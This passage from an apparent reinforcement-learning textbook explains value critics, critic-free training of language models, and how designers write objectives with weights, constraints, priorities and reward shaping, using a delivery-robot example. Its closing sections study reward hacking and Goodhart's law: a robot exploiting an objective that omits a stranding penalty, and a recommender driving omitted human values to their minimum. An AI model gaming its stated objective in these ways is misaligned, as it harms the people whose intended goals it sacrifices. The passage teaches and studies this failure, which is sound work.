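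Unlike this simple rule, temporal-difference learning makes smaller changes as its predictions improve, because its error is the difference between the reward and what the critic already predicted. A delivery at High still earns 10 points on the thousandth trip, but by then 10 + 0.9 × 42.1 matches the estimate of 47.9, so the error is zero. Albus's rule for tasks partly limits its changes too, since the gain depends on how far the result differs from the desired one.

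He considered punishment safer in this respect. Each correction reduces the error that caused it, so learning settles down by itself. But punishment also weakens connections overall, and without enough reward to balance it, he expected "lethargy". A delivery robot that learned only from strandings might end up parked at its dock, which has no value, as the "always recharge" policy shows.

### Overestimated values

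Q-learning takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high, just as the highest estimate among competing plans does. If the robot's two action values at Low have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the higher estimate averages 44.2, about 2 points above the correct maximum of 42.1.

This error occurs once per decision in a planner, but a critic's training carries it into other estimates. The inflated maximum raises the target for the previous state, and that state's inflated value then raises the target for the state before it. If the maximum is 2 points too high in every state, the values eventually rise by 0.9 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 18 points. An equal rise everywhere wouldn't change the robot's choices, but estimates for rarely tried actions usually have larger errors, so those actions can look best.

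With a *double* estimator, the robot learns two sets of action values from different experience. It uses one set to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the first set overrates an action, that error doesn't carry over to the second set's estimate. In the example, the average becomes 41.4, which is slightly too low because the first set sometimes picks the worse action. Some later systems train two critics and use the smaller estimate, which makes overestimates even less likely.

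Engineers can detect overestimation by comparing the critic's values with the returns the robot later collects. They can also check whether a value exceeds the highest return the rewards allow. The delivery robot can never earn more than 10 points a step, so any value above 100 must be wrong.

### Values that grow without limit

A more severe failure can occur when the critic combines bootstrapping, *off-policy* learning (learning from data that another policy collected), and *function approximation* (using a formula or neural network that shares parameters between states).

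Suppose a critic estimates value as w times the number of bars on the battery gauge. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. The recordings contain only one kind of step, charging from one bar to two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. If the step size is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

This happens because raising the estimate for one bar also raises the estimate for two bars, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. If the recordings also included the robot shutting down at two bars with no further reward, each update from that step would multiply w by 0.6 and more than cancel the growth. Storing a separate value for each state, or learning from complete returns, would also prevent this growth.

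Many systems calculate the target from an older, frozen copy of the critic. This slows the feedback and often helps, but in the example w would still grow, settling at 1.8 times its old value after each refresh of the copy.

A critic that bootstraps can also look accurate when it isn't. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small language model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so that any failure to score close to 100% would suggest a problem with the training method. Rewards were 0 or 1, but an ordinary critic predicted values well outside that range, and training became unstable. Restricting the critic's output to between 0 and 1 removed the extreme values.

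Qi and colleagues also measured *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's estimates account for. With bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached 1, which normally indicates an excellent fit, but training remained unstable. The targets were easy to match because they contained the critic's own earlier predictions. When they used the final reward as the target instead, explained variance fell to a believable level and training improved.

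### Rare rewards

When the only reward comes at the end of a task, one-step learning passes it back to earlier states very slowly. In a 100-step task that the machine always completes by the same route, the first success changes only the value of the last state before the end. The value of the starting state doesn't change until the hundredth success.

Combining errors over many steps helps only if λ suits the length of the task. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance report on training language models, points out that with λ at 0.95, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006. Almost everything the early steps learn then comes from the critic's own estimates. ByteDance instead made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

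λ = 1 − 1 / (αl)

Here α controls how much the system bootstraps and is not the step size. With α at 0.5, λ is 0.998 for a 1,000-step answer, and the final reward reaches the first step with a weight of 0.14.

None of this helps a machine that never succeeds. If the task is to reach a goal, engineers can relabel a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. This method is called *hindsight experience replay*. Sommer and Schilling used it to train the critic for their planner RP1, so that the critic could learn distances to many goals from recordings alone.

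### Values that go out of date

A learned value summarises past rewards and conditions, so it becomes wrong when either changes. When the building manager changes the reward for stranding from 0 to −20, a controller with a separate world model only has to recalculate its values.

A Q-learning robot has to get stranded to learn that its old values are wrong. At Low, those values are 76.4 for delivering and 69.9 for recharging. With a step size of 0.1 and average luck, the robot delivers at Low about 14 more times and gets stranded about four times before recharging has the higher value. Even then, its values are nearly 30 points too high, and after a couple of recharges it tries delivering again.

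The problem appears in the errors before it appears in the behaviour. The average error for delivering at Low was zero before the change and is 0.3 × −20 = −6 right after it. Errors that keep the same sign suggest that the values are out of date, while errors that average out to zero are probably due to chance.

If the manager reduces the penalty instead, a robot that always recharges at Low may never encounter the change. When the world changes, for example because an old battery strands the robot more often, both controllers need new experience. The one with a world model only has to re-estimate one probability before it can recalculate everything else. It can also retrain a critic on simulated trips, which takes computation but doesn't strand the robot.

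### Training language models without a critic

Since 2025, many developers have trained language models by reinforcement learning without a critic. In this training, the state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that it will end up correct. The established method, *PPO*, trains a critic to estimate this probability and limits how far each update can change the policy.

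*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a wrong answer lowers the probability of its good steps along with the bad ones. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

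*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic adds a lot of computation, because it is usually a network about as large as the model it trains. The model also often revises its reasoning during a long answer, which makes it hard to predict the result from an unfinished one. In a test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, but nearly as well when it was 1. This suggests that PPO's weakness came more from bootstrapping on an inaccurate critic than from having a critic at all.

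GRPO replaces the critic only as a training signal. Language models usually act from their stored policy, so developers discard the critic after training anyway. But a planner that uses a critic to score the end of each plan still needs it after training.

### Bringing the critic back

DeepSeek's argument about unfinished answers is partly right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested a trained critic on unfinished answers to maths problems. After 256 tokens, the critic was very good at telling hard problems from easy ones but close to chance at ranking attempts at the same problem. By 4,096 tokens, it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 84% of the time. So a critic may be a poor judge of an answer's opening and still identify where a later step went wrong.

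Researchers disagree about why critics had performed poorly. Li and colleagues blame the size of the policy updates. Their training had failed when they updated the model 2 to 16 times on each batch of answers, and became stable with one update per batch. (They also used the critic as the reward itself, which gives the model a reason to exploit the critic's biases.)

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that a critic needs to do more computation before it answers. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were hardly more accurate. Their own critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It picked the better of two possible next steps 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic.

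Shan and colleagues also used GPT-5 to estimate the values. Its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic of only 8 billion parameters. The values depend on the policy of the particular weaker model working on the problem, and a strong model can identify correct steps without being able to predict how likely that weaker model is to finish.

Several teams have reported better results with a critic:

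| Test | With a critic (%) | Without (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 60.4 | about 50 | *VAPO* |
| Six maths tests, average | 51.9 | 50.2 | Shan and colleagues |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 97.3 | 93.5 | Hou and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 29.8 | 27.0 | Hou and colleagues |

The rows use different models, so results can be compared only within each row. ByteDance also made changes unrelated to the critic, such as extra training on correct answers, which may account for some of its large gain. Most of the 1.7-point gain in the second row comes from two of the six tests, and each round of training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

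Hou and colleagues avoid groups because some attempts at a software task take far longer than others, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. With a critic, the model can learn from each attempt as soon as it finishes. Their batches contained 128 different problems, while GRPO's contained 16 problems with eight attempts each, so the greater variety could explain part of the gain. But when they kept the single attempts and replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards for each problem, performance was well below the full system's. Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

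*Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version of Hou's method, without the extensive critic training beforehand. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic-based system did better on tasks with many turns. The critic-based system fell well behind early on, when its critic was still poor. *Li²SAO* therefore proposes starting with group comparisons and switching to the critic once it has learned enough.

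### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs and found that much of the disagreement comes down to batch size, the number of attempts behind each update. Each update moves the policy in an estimated direction of improvement. They approximate how well a batch of B attempts matches the true direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

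match ≈ c / √(1 + ν / B)

Here c is how well the method would do with unlimited attempts, and ν measures its noise. A critic usually lowers the noise, but its errors can also lower c. Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group method has c = 1 and ν = 400. The method with a critic does better at 64 attempts (0.50 to 0.37), the two are equal at about 433, and the group method does better at 1,024 (0.85 to 0.76).

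The training runs broadly followed this pattern. In maths, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO had caught up or moved ahead by a batch size of 1,024. For agents working at a computer's command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. Wei and colleagues trained each agent system only once, so the exact figures for agents are uncertain.

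The critic was more useful in longer tasks. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, GRPO beat every version of PPO in 5-step episodes when each batch had 16 or more attempts. In 200-step episodes, the versions of PPO that bootstrapped only lightly still did best even with 65,536 attempts per batch. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, had also found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO on classic control problems, except short ones such as balancing a pole on a cart.

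Which method needs less computing also depends on the batch size. One PPO agent trained with batches of 128 matched a GRPO agent trained with batches of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, the two methods' scores were tied, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computing than PPO. A physical robot usually has to learn from small batches, because every attempt takes real time and nobody can return the robot to exactly the same state for sixteen tries.

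## Writing an objective the machine can optimise

So far, the delivery robot's rewards have been taken as given, but someone had to decide to use rewards and then choose the numbers. Designers can also give a machine a goal to reach, a limit to stay within or a ranked list of objectives.

### Goals and running costs

The simplest objective is a *goal state*, such as "the parcel is in room 12". The optimiser needs a test for whether it has reached the goal. It usually also needs a measure of distance, because a yes-or-no test doesn't show whether the search is getting closer.

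Under a goal, all successes count as equal, and so do all failures. A robot that delivers the parcel and then runs out of battery in the doorway has done as well as one that gets home. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal, walking into the fire is no worse than standing still forever. Goals given as pictures, by contrast, specify too much, since a picture also fixes the position of every chair.

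A *running cost* is a penalty added at each step, for example for the time or energy used. It requires a measurement at every step, but it gives the optimiser constant feedback. Classic planning programs combine a running cost with a goal and look for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total cost.

Penalising every step can make failure the best choice when a task can end early. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a crash carries a penalty of 10 and ends the task, and there is no discounting. A robot 30 steps from its goal then does better by crashing at once than by reaching the goal. Adding the same number to every reward can therefore change which behaviour is best in a task that can end early, though not in one that never ends.

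### Weights as exchange rates

Most real objectives combine several considerations in a weighted sum. The delivery robot's is

reward = 10 × parcels − 20 × strandings − 1 × recharges at Low

The optimiser needs only this one number, so every method described so far works with it. The ratio between two weights sets how much of one outcome offsets the other, so here one stranding offsets two delivered parcels.

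Over a long run, a robot that always delivers completes about 77 parcels per 100 steps and gets stranded 23 times. A robot that recharges at Low completes 50 parcels and never gets stranded. With the discount factor of 0.9, always delivering is the best policy if the penalty for stranding is below about 14.5, and recharging at Low is best above that. Raising the penalty from 14 to 15 therefore changes the best policy, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. A designer who gradually adjusts a weight may see no change in behaviour over a wide range of values and then a sudden change.

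Weights can also imply a tolerance for harm that nobody intended. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest checking for this by finding the odds at which a risky option scores the same as a safe one. Suppose a car gets 10 for completing a trip, −10 for crashing and −5 for staying parked. Driving and parking have the same average score when one trip in four succeeds, so driving scores higher even with almost three crashes for every successful trip.

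For some compromise policies, no choice of weights gives them the highest score. Suppose a third policy for the robot completes 60 parcels per 100 steps with 12 strandings, and recharging carries no penalty. This policy scores higher than the cautious one only if the penalty for a stranding is less than 0.83 parcels, and higher than constant delivery only if the penalty is more than 1.55. No weight satisfies both conditions. The robot could do better on average by switching between the two extreme policies, but a manager who wants every day to be tolerable may still prefer the compromise.

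One way to limit the influence of a secondary consideration is to cap what it adds to the score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language-model agents that search for information. The agents get a score from 0 to 1 for the answer, plus 0.25 times a score from 0 to 1 for finding useful material. A fully correct answer therefore outranks a completely wrong one, however good the searches were. Between those extremes, the bonus can still reverse the order. An answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85 in total, more than an answer that scores 0.8 after a search that found nothing useful.

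### The discount factor is also a choice of values

Discounting gives later outcomes less weight than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, damage valued at −50 that occurs 50 steps from now counts as only −0.26, so the robot would accept that damage to avoid a single recharge now.

The right discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If engineers halve the step and leave the factor at 0.9, the robot discounts the future twice as fast in real time. They would have to raise the factor to about 0.95 to keep the same objective.

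Designers don't have to use a single discount factor for everything. They can discount harms more slowly than benefits if the machine estimates the two separately. According to work by Silviu Pitis, one fixed factor also can't express every reasonable set of preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses that work and lets the factor vary with what happens at each step.

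### Constraints

A constraint limits a quantity instead of weighing it against others. A *hard* constraint, such as a minimum battery charge, suits a robot whose model can rule out a violation completely. If every delivery carries a tiny chance of stranding the robot, the only plan that satisfies the constraint is to stay on the dock.

A *probabilistic* constraint allows a small chance of violation. If each delivery at Low had a 1% chance of stranding the robot, a 5% limit for the day would permit five such deliveries, with a combined risk of 4.9%. The controller has to count the deliveries it has already made at Low. If it applies a fresh 5% limit each time it replans, it will never stop making them, and after 100 deliveries the chance of at least one stranding is 63%.

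Much research on safe learning uses a third kind, which limits the expected total cost:

maximise the expected sum of γᵗ rₜ, subject to: expected sum of γ꜀ᵗ cₜ ≤ d

Here cₜ measures the safety violations at step t, γ꜀ is the discount factor for those violations, and d is the limit. A limit on an average permits an occasional terrible day if the other days are good enough. It can also require random behaviour. If the manager allows 10 strandings per 100 steps, the delivery robot does best by delivering at Low with a probability of 54%, which yields 62 parcels.

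The optimiser needs a second value function for the cost. SPOWL, a 2025 system by Latyshev and colleagues, learns one set of critics for reward and another for safety costs. For its stored policy, it raises the weight on cost while the predicted cost exceeds a limit set by the designer, so training determines how much cost counts relative to reward.

The reward and cost critics need different precautions. When learning reward values, SPOWL uses the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimation. For costs, averaging the estimates worked best. Using the lowest made the machine underestimate danger and led to serious violations, while using the highest made its behaviour worse in other ways.

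Choosing the limit for a planner is hard. Early in training the policy is unsafe and the predicted long-term costs are high, so a strict fixed limit rules out nearly every plan, and the machine explores and learns little. Looser limits led to many more violations. Counting costs only over the three planned steps didn't solve the problem, since a limit of one violation per plan still allows about 70 in a 200-step episode. SPOWL instead sets the limit to the average predicted cost of plans drawn from its cautious policy, so the limit tightens as that policy improves.

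The results show what safety cost in several simulated tasks. TD-MPC2 is a similar planner that ignores safety.

| Task | Reward, TD-MPC2 | Violations, TD-MPC2 | Reward, SPOWL | Violations, SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 | 34.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 38.9 | 2.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

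The loss of reward ranged from 2% to 70%, which a designer could hardly have guessed from the limit alone. Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that the machine will meet it. In PointGoal2, an older method with a limit of 2 per episode ended training at 35.9 and earned almost no reward. SPOWL can also commit violations early in training, which matters if the training is done on a real robot.

### Strict priorities

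With strict priorities, the machine does as well as it can on the first objective and uses the second only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. Mathematicians call this order *lexicographic*, because dictionaries sort words the same way. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train machines this way, with a separate value function for each objective. In each state, the machine keeps the actions whose value for the first objective is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest value for the second.

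If the delivery robot's first priority is to avoid strandings and its second is to deliver parcels, it recharges at Low and delivers at High. This is the right policy, and nobody had to choose a penalty to get it. But if delivering at High carried a one-in-a-million risk of stranding, the robot would never deliver, because no number of parcels can make up for any increase in risk.

The tolerance softens this, and learned values need one anyway because they almost never tie exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds the right policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between any two action values, but a designer doesn't know that gap beforehand, which makes the tolerance awkward to set. They also prove that a larger tolerance τ eventually lowers the value achieved on the first objective by at most τ/(1 − γ). For the delivery robot, that limit is ten times the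 tolerance.

Priorities suit a designer who wants as much safety as possible but doesn't know how much is achievable, while constraints suit one who can say how much safety is enough. A hybrid of the two treats the first objective as satisfied once it passes a threshold, then moves on to the next. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods for this hybrid had no guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply, and that some of them never reached the goal.

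### A bonus that stops deliveries

Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add a bonus for behaviour that usually helps, which is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of 19 papers on learning to drive. The rewarded behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. Each is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic cyclist.

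Suppose the manager worries about flat batteries and adds 10 to the delivery robot's reward for every recharge. A robot that delivers at High and recharges at Low now has a value at High of (10 + 0.9 × 9) ÷ 0.19 = 95.3. A robot that sits at the charger with a full battery receives 10 at every step, for a value of 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100, so the best policy is to stop delivering.

For a bonus of b, sitting at the charger is worth 10b and working is worth (9.1 + 0.9b) ÷ 0.19, so the robot stops working when b exceeds 9.1. Smaller bonuses are harmless only because of this robot's battery. With the better battery, which strands it only one time in ten, the robot should always deliver, but any bonus above about 5.8 makes it recharge at Low instead.

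Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the same problem with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Both failures involve a loop that pays out each time the machine goes round it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that closes the loophole. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays

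bonus = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Their theorem states that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potentials are. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare it to potentials in physics: a hiker who walks in a circle ends at the same height, however hilly the path.

With potentials of 10 for High and 0 for Low, the delivery robot's rewards become:

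| Battery | Action | Old reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Deliver | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| High | Recharge | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Low | Deliver, and succeed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Low | Deliver, and get stranded | −20 | 9 | −11 |
| Low | Recharge | −1 | 9 | 8 |

Recharging at Low still earns a bonus of 9, but the robot loses 10 points when it uses the charge and 1 point when it recharges a full battery. Solving the Bellman equation with the new rewards gives values of 37.9 at High and 42.1 at Low, which are the old values minus the potentials. Recharging at High is now worth 33.1 and delivering at Low is worth 40.5. Both are below the values of those states, so the best policy is unchanged.

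Over a whole run, each state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount, so everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that can end, the final states should have a potential of 0, or the robot will gain by ending in one rather than another.

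Shaping also makes the robot's problem easier. With the new rewards, a controller can act correctly by comparing only immediate rewards. At Low it compares 3.7 for delivering with 8 for recharging, and at High it compares 0 with −1. The potentials serve as the terminal value in one-step planning. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the theorem that the ideal potential is the true value function, which would leave nothing to learn. Designers can instead use a rough guess, such as the negative of the distance to the goal.

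Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe in every environment. A designer who knows the environment well can safely use other bonuses, as the harmless ones below 9.1 show, but has to check each case. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes exactly the same updates if, instead of receiving the bonus, it starts with its action values raised by the potentials. A designer who only wants to give a hint can therefore do so more simply, by putting it in the initial values and leaving the objective alone.

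### Whether one number can be enough

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the separate claim that pursuing a reward in a rich enough environment would produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. In its example, a machine that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects might end up learning about tides, tools and persuasion. The paper adds that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

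In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums miss some compromises and can't represent strict priorities. They also object to the pebble collector on safety grounds, because a capable machine that maximises one simple quantity may sacrifice everything its designers left out of it.

The objection about priorities is mathematically correct but weaker in practice. When a machine has finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough weight on the first objective reproduces a strict priority, though the designer still has to find that weight. For the delivery robot, any stranding penalty above 14.5 is large enough. *Reward is enough* could still be right about intelligence even if no reward can express some goals, because its claim requires only that some rewards produce the abilities.

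Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a set of preferences must satisfy for a reward to express it. They consider preferences between histories (everything that happens to the machine) and between gambles on histories. The reward has to be *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the latest step. Such a reward exists, together with a discount factor for each kind of step, if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

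| Axiom | Requirement | Objective that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Goods that nobody can compare |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Circular preferences |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, at the same odds, keeps their order | A limit on average cost |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priorities |
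| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount factor | Goals that depend on earlier steps |

The first four axioms are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for rational choice under uncertainty. They guarantee a score for every whole history. The fifth lets designers split that score into rewards for individual steps.

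A limit on the average rate of a bad outcome violates independence. Suppose the manager wants as many parcels delivered as possible, with at most 0.5 strandings a day on average. Plan A delivers 10 parcels a day with no strandings, and plan B delivers 20 with one. A is better, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays on its dock. A then averages 5 parcels a day with no strandings, and B averages 10 with 0.5 strandings. B is now better, because it is within the limit and delivers more parcels.

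This seems better read as a warning about constraints than as a defect of rewards, since few managers would want the ranking of two plans to depend on how often the robot is idle for the day. Completeness is more debatable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that designers who accept the reward hypothesis rule out incomparable goals from the start, often without noticing.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

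Abel and colleagues start from tasks instead of axioms. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each type, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In a smaller version, a robot passes two junctions on every trip and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. A reward that makes both acceptable policies best must make left and right equally good at each junction. Turning left twice is then just as good, though the task forbids it. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes.

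Including the first turn in the state easily fixes the failure at the junctions, because a reward can then depend on that turn. Engineers can often fix such failures by adding a little memory, but this leaves a larger problem to solve.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be odder than the ones people want done, so this doesn't show how often designers will meet the problem. A more practical result, for machines that are moved to new places, is that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all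 of them.

If the designer already knows the one right policy, there is always a reward that makes it optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and −1 for anything else. This is little help to a designer who needs the optimiser to find the policy.

For most engineers, a stronger reason to keep several numbers is that people can read and revise them. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a machine learn the results of many possible trade-offs, and that a person choose among them and review the choice after something goes wrong. The delivery robot's manager may not know whether the penalty for a stranding should be 14 points or 15, but can probably say at once whether 27 more parcels are worth 23 strandings.

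## What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Suppose the delivery robot's designer forgets to include the 20-point penalty for each stranding. The *stated objective*, which the designer gives the machine, then covers only parcels and recharges. The *intended objective*, what the building manager wants, also includes the penalty. Researchers call a stated objective that stands in for an intended one a *proxy*.

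The best policy under this stated objective is to deliver every time, as in the earlier case where getting stranded carried no penalty. From Low, that policy has a value of 76.4 under the stated objective but only 29.1 under the intended one, where the robot could have achieved 42.1 by recharging.

A better optimiser doesn't help, because the robot has already found the best policy for the objective it has. The world model isn't at fault either. It predicts strandings correctly, but the score ignores them, so the checks that catch model exploitation find nothing wrong. A robot that optimises less thoroughly actually does better, as the table shows for robots that always deliver at High:

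| Chance of delivering at Low | Stated value at Low | True value at Low |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 41.2 |
| 20% | 47.0 | 40.2 |
| 50% | 55.8 | 36.9 |
| 100% | 76.4 | 29.1 |

This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the stated objective and badly on the intended one. The recharging bonus that stopped deliveries had a similar effect, although there the designer added a reward instead of leaving out a penalty.

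The problem may not show up at first. A robot that begins by always recharging has a value of −1 at Low. If it first learns to deliver at High, the stated and true values both rise to 42.1, and someone who stopped watching then would conclude that the objective worked. The true value falls only when the robot learns to deliver at Low.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

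| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal by some error, and choosing high scores partly selects for error | The robot with this week's best record was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extremes | Faster deliveries please customers until the robot starts throwing parcels |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Reliable robots log few faults, but switching off the log doesn't make a robot reliable |
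| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | Staff mark every parcel "urgent" to get it sooner |

The regressional form is the same effect as the optimizer's curse, and it is fairly mild. If true quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the apparent gain:

share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

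With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. More optimisation still raises the true result, only by less than the score suggests.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors in the score are common enough compared with extreme differences in true quality, then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score tends to mean lower quality. Tests on ordinary cases rarely include such errors, so they are unlikely to reveal the problem.

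The robot with the missing cost is closest to the extremal form. The stated and intended objectives agree exactly as long as the robot recharges at Low, but optimisation leads it to the behaviour where they differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the machine's behaviour changes sharply.

### Objectives that leave out a shared resource

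A designer can safely omit from the objective anything the machine doesn't affect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the opposite case, in which everything people care about competes for the same limited resources.

In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. A constraint limits how high they can all be at once. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower that attribute and use the freed resources to raise one included in its objective.

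Their example is a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6.4, and none can fall below 0. The total benefit is 18.8. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, its own score keeps rising. The total benefit rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at 0.

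The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the objective omits must be able to become bad enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any chosen level, whichever optimisation method the robot uses.

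The theorem gives no timescale for this, and the first steps may well be beneficial. It assumes that nobody changes the objective and that the robot can keep optimising indefinitely. The delivery robot has only two battery levels and two actions, so its losses are limited. Even when it delivers every time, it is worth more than a robot that stays on its dock.

### Proxies that are safe for every policy

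*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe no matter which policies a machine tries. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy total never lowers the true total.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth more together. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a less valuable set of clean rooms, because the one omitted room can't outweigh a room that counts.

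That proxy fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic with 60% probability and never cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.6 on both objectives. If it cleans the attic with 50% probability and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true objective. Optimising the proxy would therefore select the first policy, which is worse on the true objective.

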